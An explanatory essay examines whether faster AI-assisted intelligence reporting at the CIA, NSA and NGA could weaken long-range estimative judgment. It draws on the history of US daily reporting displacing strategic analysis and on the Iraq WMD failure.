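# Does faster AI-generated analysis degrade the judgment of the institutions that rely on it?

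## Daily reports, long-range estimates and what AI now writes

Intelligence analysis turns collected information, such as intercepted messages, satellite images and agents' reports, into judgments that a government can act on. Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes it in *AI and Expertise* as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles, so both delegate collecting and interpreting the information to an intelligence service. In the United States, 18 agencies share this work, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has been the hub of their analysis since its founding in 1947.

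Intelligence agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, translate and summarize what they collect, and occasionally to write the finished report. This lets them report faster and produce far more. It does not necessarily improve institutional judgment, which is how well an organization, rather than any one analyst or machine, forms, tests and acts on conclusions. An agency with an excellent model and excellent analysts can still judge badly if it combines their work poorly or applies them to the wrong questions. The same could happen in a bank or a ministry. Intelligence agencies are a good place to begin because they have long separated quick reporting from slow estimation and have a name for each.

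### Two kinds of intelligence

Current intelligence covers what has just happened and what it means for the coming days or weeks. Estimative intelligence consists of judgments about how a situation will develop over months or years, each with a degree of uncertainty attached. The CIA summarized the two as "looking at day-to-day events" and "looking at what might be or what might happen" on *What is intelligence*, a page for the general public.

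In *Dateline Langley*, Goodman (1984) drew on five years in senior CIA staff posts to describe how current reports differ from long-range estimates. A current report usually appears within hours of an event. The best-known long-range product, the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), takes a longer, deeper look at one international situation and presents the collective judgment of all the agencies. Under a military definition in the CIA's *Definitions of Intelligence*, current intelligence usually goes out without the normal delays.

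Tavora, an invented country, has a weak currency and an American naval base. A next-morning item about it might read: "The central bank stopped selling dollars last night, and by six o'clock queues had formed outside banks in the capital. The finance minister will probably resign this week. The unions plan a march for Saturday."

A two-year estimate on Tavora would take weeks or months to write. It might give a 65 percent chance that the government falls before the next election, mainly because shrinking foreign reserves will leave it unable to pay the army by the second winter. It would add that a loan from a neighbor would cut the chance to about 40 percent, and that a successor government would more likely than not close the base.

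The morning item could go into the President's Daily Brief (PDB), the collection of intelligence items the president receives every day, or into the CIA's Worldwide Intelligence Review. Several hundred senior officials in the executive and legislative branches receive the Review daily, according to the Belfer Center's *Intelligence Basics*. The estimate is also meant for the president, along with the cabinet members and planners who have to think about the base, but getting them to read it can be hard. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, recalled that Bush devoured the PDB but had little time for NIEs, according to American Foreign Relations' *Intelligence and Counterintelligence*.

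The two kinds overlap somewhat. American Foreign Relations treats the PDB as an example of current intelligence, while the Belfer Center describes it as emphasizing strategic analysis. Both can be right, since a daily document may contain a long-range argument. A judgment's time horizon and the time spent testing it matter more than the type of document it appears in.

Daily reports and long-range estimates go wrong in different ways. A daily item can get a fact wrong or arrive after the minister has left. The items can also be right every morning for a year without anyone considering what they show together. An estimate can rest on an assumption that no one goes back to check, such as that the army will wait for its pay, or hedge so heavily that no outcome would count against it. A mistake in a daily item usually comes to light within the week, but one in a two-year estimate may take two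 years to show, and by then its author has probably moved to another post.

Goodman's account of the Iranian revolution describes a strong pull toward daily reports well before AI. As demonstrations against the shah grew, officials repeatedly compared them with the protests of 1963, judged them less severe, and assumed he could put down the unrest as he had then. The director of central intelligence could not get the agencies to examine that assumption systematically. Managers at the CIA put most of their emphasis on current reports, partly because they feared blame for any later debacle if they supplied anything else. Reviewing basic assumptions seemed too academic for a crisis. A proper estimate might not have helped, since by Goodman's account nobody in or out of government forecast Ayatollah Khomeini's rise.

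### What the agencies use AI for

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a Washington audience that the agency had used AI to create its first autonomous intelligence report. *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) and Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* both cover the speech, but neither gives the report's subject, length or readers. It is also unclear whether the report dealt with current events or made a longer-range assessment. This matters because a machine-written digest of yesterday's troop movements would raise quite different problems from a machine-written two-year estimate.

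Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) notes that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024, so the report may be a "first" only because no human took part in writing it. Even that depends on what counts as a report. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and mapping, was circulating fully automated products by June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, which draws on a talk by the agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth. A template around each of these products labels it "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and states whether a machine interpreted the image or handled the dissemination. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to have this information so that they could ask further questions. He named targeting, warning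 and the safety of navigation as areas where a human may still need to double-check the model.

The single report is a small part of the CIA's work with AI. The agency tested about 300 AI projects in 2025, for purposes such as translation and processing large datasets. Ellis expects all of its analytic platforms to include "AI co-workers" within the next couple of years. These would use a classified version of generative AI to draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards, test conclusions and flag trends for an analyst to review. Ellis also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

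Ellis promised that the co-workers "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that humans would make the key decisions. But the listed tasks include drafting key judgments, the conclusions at the head of an assessment that a busy reader is most likely to read, and whoever drafts them does at least some of the thinking. The list also includes checking a draft against standards and testing its conclusions. Tired people skip these chores, so a machine that did them reliably could make analysis more careful.

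Some of this is already in daily use. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes OSIRIS, a CIA tool in which large language models (AI systems that produce text) summarize great volumes of public material and answer analysts' questions through a chatbot. The piece also draws from Ellis's remarks questions that analysts now face in practice, before there are rules to settle them: how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, how much confidence to attach to a machine's insight, and how to tell machine synthesis from human judgment.

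The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, mostly plans to use AI to process more information. David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that AI could let the agency "triage so much more". According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, analysts would evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than they can with present methods, which may take days or weeks. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants access to all models and says the goal is to enhance analysts' abilities without replacing them, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. Kosiba has also said that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output. The fuller quotation, in ExecutiveGov, shows that this checking is meant to ensure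 compliance with the law, which does not guarantee that a report is accurate.

Most of these uses help turn raw material into a first report faster. None of these officials described a machine-written long-range estimate. The head of the CIA is also pushing for speed. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) complained of a culture that "too often emphasized process over speed" and promised to take "smart risks" and "course correct as we go". He also insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow". Correcting course is sensible when mistakes show up soon, but it works less well for a judgment that nobody can score for two years.

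### The worry in 2026

That delay is close to the center of some analysts' concerns. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay of September 2026, Edmondson grants that digital systems have sped up the way analysts combine and present information. But platforms that reward speed and legibility, meaning work that a reader can take in and use at a glance, can gradually make it harder to sustain deeper understanding and what Edmondson calls epistemic restraint, roughly the willingness to claim no more than one knows. Nobody intends this, and Edmondson attributes it to selection effects in the digital environment. Such an effect could arise if quick, clear items get noticed and slow, qualified ones do not. Analysts would then come to write more quick, clear items, even if no manager ever told them to.

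Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. The essay recommends that analysts choose their posture explicitly, deciding openly how to approach a problem instead of leaving that to the system. Edmondson works at the Office of Naval Intelligence, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites as an example of an office that specializes in long-range threat analysis, so the criticism comes from someone who does the slower kind of work.

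A related worry in the profession is that analysts may give a language model's prose more weight than the evidence behind it deserves, because it sounds authoritative whether or not it is correct. Under a deadline or a heavy workload, they may accept it uncritically. Analysts can also use the model while they are still deciding how to frame the problem, and its influence at that stage is hard to see in the finished product.

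Both worries are plausible arguments about how harm could come about, but they do not establish how often it does or how large it is. Edmondson's version is also hard to test. If the damage seldom appears as an immediate error, a year without visible blunders does not refute the claim, but it is hardly evidence for it. Any test would have to specify in advance what worse judgment would look like.

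### Four tests of worse judgment

One test is accuracy and calibration on long-range questions. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If the agencies give a 65 percent chance to each of a hundred events, about 65 should happen, and if only 45 do, the agencies were overconfident. Accuracy must also include telling Tavora apart from its calmer neighbors, because if one government in ten falls in any two-year period, an office could write "10 percent" beside every country and be perfectly calibrated but useless. The questions must be long-range because AI could improve daily reports while the two-year estimate gets worse, and an average over both would hide the loss.

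Detecting wrong advice is a different skill. It requires analysts to notice a mistake in the machine's draft when other evidence in their own files contradicts it. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's advice against such evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Experimenters can measure this bias by planting errors, but a fair score also has to count the good advice that people reject, because an analyst who catches every machine error by distrusting everything has gained very little.

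An NIE pools the judgments of many agencies, which helps to the extent that the agencies make different mistakes. Suppose three agencies each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If all three start from one model's draft and adopt its answer, and that model is also right 70 percent of the time, the vote is right only 70 percent of the time. The vote is also unanimous every time, which makes it look more convincing, but the agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right because the agencies' errors are correlated, meaning they make the same mistakes together.

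The last test is the quality of the decisions governments make. An estimate, good or bad, has no effect if nobody reads it, as Bush's reading habits suggest. This test matters most but is the hardest to apply, because sensible decisions sometimes turn out badly and governments keep many of the relevant papers secret. Results on the four tests can also differ, since a shared model might well make every agency more accurate and less independent at the same time.

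### From faster reports to worse decisions

Put together, the worries amount to a causal chain:

1. AI makes a short report cheaper and quicker to produce.
2. Agencies produce more of them, and the time of analysts and readers moves from long-range work to daily work. This is crowding out: effort on one kind of work falls because another kind has become cheaper or better rewarded.
3. More output reaches the same number of reviewers, who can give less time to each item.
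4. People who see the machine's conclusion before they have formed their own tend to accept it, errors included.
5. Analysts lose practice at forming judgments, and offices that rely on the same models begin to share mistakes.
6. Leaders act on conclusions that are worse than they used to be and look just as good.

Officials and commentators who favor the new tools dispute different steps in this argument. Lieutenant General James Adams, who directs the Defense Intelligence Agency, expects machines to take over rote tasks and free analysts to concentrate on analysis. If Adams is right, the second step is reversed, and analysts gain time for long-range work. That depends on how managers use the time, and in Goodman's story, managers asked for more current reports during a crisis.

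The Cipher Brief's *Case for analytic tradecraft reform*, another opinion piece, bears on the fourth step. It concedes that timeliness conflicts with rigor. But analysts have a duty to test their conclusions against competing explanations, and AI can now do this laborious work at scale. Giving an analyst rival hypotheses is nearly the opposite of giving them a single answer to approve.

The Cipher Brief's piece on the uneven speed of modernization notes that an analyst may get machine-made correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate and for someone to validate the sources and approve the product. This slow review could act as a safeguard, or people in a hurry could decide to shorten it.

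Much of the chain is too new for anyone to have observed it in an intelligence agency for long. The exception is the shift of effort from long-range to daily work, which American agencies were complaining about decades before they had language models.

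## How daily reporting displaced long-range analysis in US intelligence

### From wartime research to an office for estimates

The American tradition of deep intelligence research began in the Second World War at the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), a forerunner of the CIA. In 1942, as American forces prepared to invade North Africa, scholars under Sherman Kent in the OSS's Research and Analysis branch wrote detailed studies of the region's ports and railways, mostly from books, trade journals and statistical almanacs. The next year, the branch's economists in London used similar research to recommend bombing German fighter factories and then oil production. By the end of 1944, a fuel shortage had all but grounded the Luftwaffe. *The Intelligence Community's Neglect of Strategic Intelligence* (Heidenrich, 2007) treats these studies as a standard the agencies no longer meet.

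President Truman closed the OSS in October 1945, and the State Department took over its research branch. In January 1946, before the CIA existed, Truman appointed the first director of central intelligence. One of the first jobs he gave the new office was to summarize the cables, reports and dispatches that reached the White House each day, according to *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947* (Warner and McDonald, 2005).

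Estimates got off to a worse start. In January 1949 Allen Dulles and two other intelligence veterans told the National Security Council that the CIA was neglecting estimates and had become "just one more intelligence agency". They proposed a small group that would draw on every agency's specialist work and write estimates for all the main agencies to approve. Little came of the idea until June 1950, when North Korea's invasion of the South took the CIA by surprise. Walter Bedell Smith, who became director that October, was angry to find that the agency had no current, coordinated estimate of the situation in Korea. He broke up the office responsible. A Board of National Estimates, with its own staff, took over the NIEs, a second office wrote the president's daily bulletin, and a third did research that the other agencies did not cover.

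Smith's arrangement shielded the estimators somewhat from daily deadlines. Heidenrich describes another protection, which was partly a side effect of secrecy. Cold War analysts seldom met the officials who read their work, and Kent, by then at the CIA, thought too much contact with policymakers was a greater danger than isolation. Isolation could leave the analysts out of touch, but it also gave them time to study.

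The emphasis on daily reporting was recognized as a problem by 1976, before the Iranian crisis in which Goodman saw CIA managers put current reports first. The final report of Frank Church's 1975–76 Senate investigation, *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), has a chapter on the CIA's finished analysis. The contents list at the AARC Public Library includes two sections of that chapter titled "The 'Current Events' Syndrome" and "Overload on Analysts and Consumers", where consumers are the officials who read intelligence.

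### After the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union was a cautious adversary that gave analysts decades to learn about it. When it collapsed, Robert Gates, director of central intelligence from 1991 to 1993, set out to end the analysts' isolation. He argued that they could not be relevant or timely unless they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers". An official commission agreed in 1996. Heidenrich credits such close support with successes like the capture of Saddam Hussein, but thinks the reform went too far. Officials with analysts at hand asked them about whatever was urgent that day.

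Much the same happened with the armed forces, according to *Curing Analytic Pathologies* (Cooper, 2005), a study published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Before the 1991 Gulf War, most regional commanders could not expect direct, timely help from national collection systems such as satellites. During the war they saw what such help could do, and they came to want it in real time. Interventions in Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo, along with long patrols over Iraq, then kept American forces in action almost continually, and supporting them took first priority.

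The agencies had also cut many of their mid-level and senior analysts in the early 1990s, and later hired many new ones. In 2006 General Michael Hayden, then the nominee to run the CIA, told Congress that the agency had ten analysts with less than four years' experience for every one with more than ten. That ratio excludes analysts with four to ten years' experience. Another official estimated that about half of the analysts across all the agencies had less than five years' experience. Heidenrich also cites a former assistant secretary of state, who said the agencies had neglected strategic intelligence for so long that most analysts no longer knew how to do it.

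### One analyst's hours

Heidenrich also quotes an unnamed analyst who recalled once having 60 percent of working time available for long-term products, and only 20 to 25 percent about 15 years later. Heidenrich introduces the remark as a complaint heard in a survey of hundreds of analysts, but the figures are one person's recollection, not a survey result.

Rob Johnston, an anthropologist with a research fellowship at the CIA, conducted the survey and published the results in 2005 as *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community*. He drew on 489 interviews, focus groups, and two years of watching analysts work and sometimes taking part. The study was not a sample survey and cannot yield an average. Johnston was looking for conditions that harm analysis, which was bound to bring out complaints, and he admits he came to sympathize a good deal with the people making them. The research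 began four days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and he concedes it has no comparable baseline.

The drop from 60 percent could also have other causes. Someone who has spent 15 years in an agency may well have moved into a job with more meetings and coordination, even if other analysts' work hadn't changed. One person's share of time also doesn't measure how much long-term work the agency does in total. Ten analysts who each spend 60 percent of their time on long-term work supply the equivalent of six full-time researchers. At 22.5 percent each, an agency would need about 27 analysts to supply the same. An agency that hired enough people could therefore produce as much long-range work as before, even if every analyst accurately reported having less time for it.

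The dates also make it hard to use the figure to assign blame. Since the interviews began in late 2001 and the book came out in 2005, "15 years ago" falls around the late 1980s. The end of the Cold War, Gates's reform, the spread of e-mail and the September 11 attacks all happened between then and the book's publication.

The evidence supports the direction of the change better than its size. Most of the analysts Johnston interviewed named time as one of their greatest constraints, and Johnston's observations in their offices agreed. They described a shift across the agencies toward short-term questions. One reported doing "most of my real analysis on my own time", after a workday of messages and coordination. Another wished for a degree in journalism instead of political science. Managers and analysts also repeatedly told the presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction, which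 reported in 2005, that they could not find time for long-term research. Cooper served on that commission's staff, so Johnston, Cooper and the commission are not wholly independent sources, but they used different methods and heard much the same thing.

Heidenrich defines strategic intelligence as whatever a government needs to make and carry out a strategy, over any period, and considers it an error to equate "strategic" with "long-range". The studies of North African ports, for example, were not forecasts. The article is therefore mainly evidence that deep research declined. Long-range estimates depend on such research, but it has other uses too.

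### Three jobs for the same analysts

Cooper explains the shift by separating three jobs that analysts do. Support to military operations means telling commanders where hostile units are, what equipment they have and what the terrain is like. Support to policy operations means keeping civilian officials and senior officers informed about the negotiations and disputes they are handling now. Warning and estimative intelligence means looking further ahead, to prepare leaders for events that may not happen. In Tavora, analysts doing the first job would tell the American naval commander which roads around the base are open. Those doing the second would tell the ambassador what the finance minister is likely to accept in tomorrow's loan talks. Those doing the third would assess whether the United States will still have the base in two years.

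The commander and the ambassador can ask for what they know they need, but nobody is likely to ask for warning of a danger that no one has thought of. Cooper thinks it nearly impossible by definition for policymakers to tell the agencies where to look for such a danger. The agencies also find it hard to refuse new requests. These come without extra staff or relief from older work, so the agencies have to take time from work that no particular reader is waiting for.

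Events also soon show whether operational work was right, as they do with most daily reporting. Operational work usually takes only a few steps of inference, whereas an estimate of Tavora's politics in two years takes many, with little firm evidence for the later ones. Such an estimate is uncomfortable to sign for an organization that prides itself on sticking to evidence, as Cooper says the agencies do.

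Cooper compares the two operational jobs to the center of the eye, which sees sharply across a narrow field, and warning to peripheral vision, which is blurred but quick to pick up movement. Cooper acknowledges that the boundaries between the jobs are fuzzy. A warning that an attack has begun is about as current as intelligence can be, but analysts can recognize the signs only if someone has already studied how the enemy would attack. During the Cold War, one of the most useful things warning staff could tell a president was that no attack was coming that day, and that reassurance also relied on years of research. Cuts to long-range work can therefore damage daily reporting, but only after a delay, when few people will connect the two.

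### Demand, rewards, crises and machines

Demand from the officials who read intelligence was probably the main reason daily reporting displaced long-range analysis. Cooper writes that the agencies tried several times over the preceding decade to return to long-term research, but failed because no steady group of senior officials wanted the results. The agencies were also responsible, because they chose to treat officials' requests as a plan of work. Heidenrich points out that officials never asked to set the agencies' priorities. Most were trying to get through the day, and to them "long term" meant months at best.

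Managers' performance measures also favored daily reporting. The commission on weapons of mass destruction found that agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they wrote rather than for depth or quality. Cooper traces this to the lack of any good measure of whether analysis improved a decision, which left managers counting messages processed and reports produced. By that count, the morning item about Tavora's bank queues was worth as much as the two-year estimate. Analysts could also see that writing for the President's Daily Brief advanced careers.

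Crises have not always favored the daily report. The Korean War led to a separate office for estimates. In the 1990s, however, crises came one after another, and priorities that might have been temporary never lapsed. The shortage of experienced staff was as much a result of the focus on daily reporting as a cause of it. It came too late to explain the "syndrome" that a Senate committee had named in 1976, but it made recovery harder. New analysts need experienced ones to teach them research, and they get little practice at it when they rush from one fact sheet to the next. Daily deadlines also discouraged them from digging into the kinds of books and foreign publications that Kent's scholars had used, so they relied on the secret reports already on their screens.

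Technology may also have contributed. Johnston links the faster pace of analysis to both the growing quantity of raw intelligence and readers' demand for short-term answers. Cooper describes managers in the 1990s who tried to match the speed of television news and worried that officials with so many other sources would find them irrelevant. By 2005, even with automated help, analysts could effectively review only a small part of what the agencies collected.

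Yet the pressure for daily reporting already existed when messages came by cable, and long-range analysis survived decades of new technology. Satellites were invented during the Cold War, and a 1971 White House review found that the cost of intelligence had risen sharply over the previous decade without a matching improvement in the product. Even so, Heidenrich and Cooper both describe the Cold War as the time when analysts could build deep expertise. New technology can even prompt efforts to improve analysis. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* links initiatives to improve analytic quality in the 1970s to the shocks of that decade, including the dawn of the computer age.

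The Gulf War is the best evidence that technology was a cause in its own right. Commanders came to want live satellite support only after they saw what it could do, and then they wanted as much as they could get. Rewards and priorities did more than technology to determine how analysts spent their time. Technology seems to have mattered most when it created a new service for readers to request, and less when it sped up an existing one. If that is right, a language model that speeds up analysts' drafting may matter less than one that gives any official an instant written answer, which could create new demand.

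### Did the estimates deserve to survive?

Some reformers in the mid-1990s thought that the agencies were writing too many long-range estimates and that the CIA's culture had favored such work for years. Heidenrich's complaint is nearly the opposite. Both views could be partly right if estimates kept their prestige while analysts shifted their time to other work. Heidenrich gives no yearly count of products or hours that would settle the question.

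The reformers argued mainly from comparative advantage. Stolen secrets help a great deal in finding a hidden weapons program but much less in judging how a large, well-studied economy will develop over ten years. On familiar subjects and broad trends, government analysts were mostly no better than academics and often worse. Busy officials also had little use for the results. The reformers would have kept some estimates if they were short, had individual authors, showed their sources and stated disagreements openly instead of smoothing them into a consensus.

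This argument is good but limited. The first President Bush's reading habits and the failure to foresee Khomeini's rise both lend it some support. Cooper concedes that universities and companies are likely to be ahead of the agencies in many new fields. Even Heidenrich admits that "context", which much long-range analysis offers, does not excite the average reader.

It works less well for long-range questions where secrets still matter. A professor of economics can follow Tavora's foreign reserves, but probably cannot find out that the generals have already discussed what to do if their pay stops. Readers also wanted in-depth work more than the neglect of estimates suggests, when it bore on something they had to do. Heidenrich notes that the army's Special Forces had long used detailed studies of foreign societies, and that the military was paying private companies for studies of how particular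 countries worked because the intelligence agencies were not producing them. This suggests that many estimates failed because they had little bearing on any decision, and that a shorter time horizon would not have fixed this.

The reformers also thought the agencies should reserve some resources for subjects that policymakers had not yet raised. Cooper asks for the same discretion, although the two sides disagreed about how many estimates to write.

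### Units set apart

Agencies have usually tried to protect long-range analysis by giving it its own unit. Smith's Board of National Estimates lasted until 1973, when the CIA replaced it with senior officers, each responsible for a region or subject. These officers later formed the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the NIEs. By 2007, analysts on rotation from their usual jobs were also doing strategic work in a unit under the council's guidance.

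Units set up for long-range analysis have trouble keeping their staff on it. Robert Hutchings, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, worried in the mid-2000s that its staff had become too involved in current intelligence because they were helping to prepare the president's morning briefings. The commission on weapons of mass destruction had urged that the daily brief not become the center of the analytic work of the new director of national intelligence. The people who know most about a country are the obvious people to call when it is in the news. Each request for their time is reasonable, and no single request ends the long-range work.

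Heidenrich observes that analysts who write long forecasts apart from everyone else keep most of what they learn to themselves, and that the council, with only 18 members, could hardly train thousands of analysts. Heidenrich wants senior leaders to teach the whole workforce what strategic intelligence is for. That seems optimistic on its own, since Heidenrich also writes that decrees cannot change which products analysts think will advance their careers. Cooper proposes that experienced researchers pick out and explain the important items in daily reporting, and use them to start longer conversations with readers. Research would then come first, and daily reporting would draw on it. But this would work only if managers kept daily reporting from taking up the researchers' time, which earlier efforts failed to do.

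The best-known product of a separate unit in recent years was *Global Trends*, a public report on the long-term future that the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group prepared every four years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced an overhaul of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which the office presented as a return to its core mission (ODNI, 2025). According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), the plan would cut the office from nearly 2,000 people at the start of Gabbard's tenure to about 1,300 and eliminate the Strategic Futures Group.

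ODNI's *Fact Sheet* justifies the closure by accusing the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda, and says the draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards of analysis. Former officials told the *New York Times* that the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. An outsider cannot judge between these accounts without the draft. Both describe a dispute about content, so it would be wrong to count the closure as another case of daily reporting displacing long-range analysis.

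It does show that a director can remove a separate unit in a single decision, which is another weakness of such units. Long-range work spread across many offices would be harder to find and cut. Other parts of the overhaul also favor the near term. According to the fact sheet, the agencies' advanced research arm is to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that may never prove relevant. The overhaul also moves functions from the centers for weapons proliferation, cyber threats and foreign influence into other parts of ODNI, including the National Intelligence Council. That could give the council's estimators more expertise to draw on, or it could add to their daily monitoring work.

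Leaders may now want less long-range analysis. *A Declining Demand for Strategic Intelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that this is happening in the United States and Israel. Both governments have turned to preventive force, as in the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the campaign against Iran that followed. A government that has decided to destroy a capability needs to know where it is, and has less use for analysis of how the adversary intends to use it. Leaders also increasingly decide for themselves which threats are imminent, and they distrust their agencies' judgment, in Israel's case after the failure to understand Hamas before the October 2023 attack. Falling demand would reduce supply, which would reduce demand further.

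The argument relies on inferring what leaders want from what they do, and two governments at war are a small sample. A leader can read a long-range assessment carefully and still choose force. The piece leaves open whether American and Israeli leaders received any assessment of what might happen in the Strait of Hormuz before the 2026 campaign against Iran began. If they did not, perhaps nobody asked for one or nobody had time to write it.

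## Did the shift make judgments worse?

Analysts shifted their time toward daily reporting, but that alone does not show that the agencies' judgments got worse. The best-documented test is Iraq in 2002. The presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, read both the long-range estimate and some of the daily briefs, then compared them with what searchers found after the invasion.

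In the October 2002 NIE on Iraq's weapons, the agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, possessed biological weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* recounts that all of these judgments were wrong. The commission considered the agencies' suspicions reasonable, because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and had hidden a large nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. But it faulted the agencies for letting suspicion become a presumption and for not telling readers how little evidence they had.

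### One source, a hundred reports

The claim about biological weapons relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service refused to let American officers question him but passed its notes to the Pentagon's human-intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Officials at the Pentagon service regarded it as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts could check that his story was consistent and technically possible, but those checks could not show whether he had seen what he described.

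The agencies' language became firmer over two years, although their main source stayed the same:

| Date | Document or speaker | Wording on Iraq's biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | A single source "suggests" production, which the agencies "cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons center | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to senators | "We know" Iraq has developed mobile production |
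| October 2002 | NIE | "High confidence" that Iraq "has" such weapons |

The NIE attributed its claim about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources", but about 100 of the roughly 103 reports came from Curveball. Three other people had supplied one report each. One of them retracted the story a year after the NIE. The Pentagon's service had issued a notice in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it failed to recall the original report, and analysts began using it again in July. Curveball was a fabricator too, and the CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004.

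Several independent sources justify more confidence in a claim than several reports from one source. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each source is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Five independent sources raise the odds to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent. Five reports that repeat one source's story raise them only to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. Analysts often could not tell these cases apart, because CIA reports usually did not show whether a series came from one person or several. Four former senior intelligence officers, whom the CIA had hired to review its work on Iraq, found that collectors too often described the same source in different ways, which made one source look like several (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005, *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*).

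Analysts also explained away evidence against Curveball. Images from 2001 showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive American satellites. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service warned that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said.

His story also affected judgments about chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons program. Curveball's reports pushed them back, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The commission calls this "layering," which means building one judgment on another without carrying over the first one's uncertainty.

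Analysts working on the chemical estimate also misread the growing volume of satellite imagery. Coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, but nobody told the analysts how much it had grown. They saw more trucks at more depots and concluded that Iraqi activity had increased, though much of the apparent increase may have come from the additional imagery.

### What the daily briefs added

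According to the WMD Commission, the President's Daily Brief had many of the same faults, only worse. Its articles were too short to express much doubt, and some headlines were more alarming than the text. Frequent items on one subject also made it seem that confirmation was growing, even when they all came from the same source.

When a senior official asked the briefer a follow-up question, the answer usually came back as another item in the same format, which added to the volume. One official's strong interest in Iraq could therefore produce a series of items on the subject, which might persuade other officials that it was more important than they had thought.

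The commission's overview describes the daily reports as "more alarmist and less nuanced than the NIE", a passage the White House (2005) later quoted. But the commission also found that the intelligence in them was not "markedly different". The daily format seems to have made a mistaken conclusion look more certain rather than to have caused it. The evidence for this is limited, because the commission saw only some of the briefs and inferred their effect on readers from how they were written. Still, the inference is plausible, since officials who had read confident items for months may well have read more certainty into the NIE than its drafters intended.

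Kerr and colleagues saw a similar effect in conversation. Frequent personal briefings lacked the formal caveats of a written paper, and quick, confident answers made the agencies appear to know more than they did.

### An estimate written in three weeks

Senator Richard Durbin requested the National Intelligence Estimate on September 9, 2002, and wanted it within three weeks. An estimate on such a subject normally takes several months, including at least one for review and coordination. Three people drafted separate sections, and the agencies argued over the whole text in a single long session.

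Haste certainly made the document less clear. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted certain high-strength aluminum tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the most expertise in nuclear technology, disagreed. The tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. An expert committee on nuclear intelligence might have explained this dispute properly, but it did not meet on the subject in the weeks before the drafting sessions.

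The WMD Commission nevertheless concluded that the deadline "did not substantially affect" the judgments. This conclusion relies heavily on the word of people who wrote the estimate, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The agencies had held their main beliefs about Iraq for years. Kerr and colleagues found that the weapons analysis depended on information acquired largely before late 1998, and that writing an NIE mostly meant compiling judgments from earlier products and debating disagreements. With six months instead of three weeks, the drafters might have produced a neater estimate with the same judgments.

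The estimate was also 90 pages long, almost twice the average for an NIE, which suggested a wealth of evidence and encouraged people to read only the summary. The drafters stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program before admitting, on page 13, that they knew even less about the program than they had before the Gulf War.

It is hard to blame daily reporting when the agencies made their worst judgment in an estimate, the kind of long-range analysis that daily reporting had supposedly taken resources from. A long-range format does not by itself prevent bad judgments.

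Both reviews partly support the argument that years of short-term work had left the agencies without the research a real estimate needs, so the NIE was an estimate in name only. Kerr and colleagues thought the move to short-term products had weakened analytic rigor. But the commission doubted that closer study of Iraqi politics would have changed the conclusions about weapons, because the regional specialists shared the same assumptions about Saddam. Kerr and colleagues also thought a fresh look at the assumptions was unlikely to have overturned such firmly held views.

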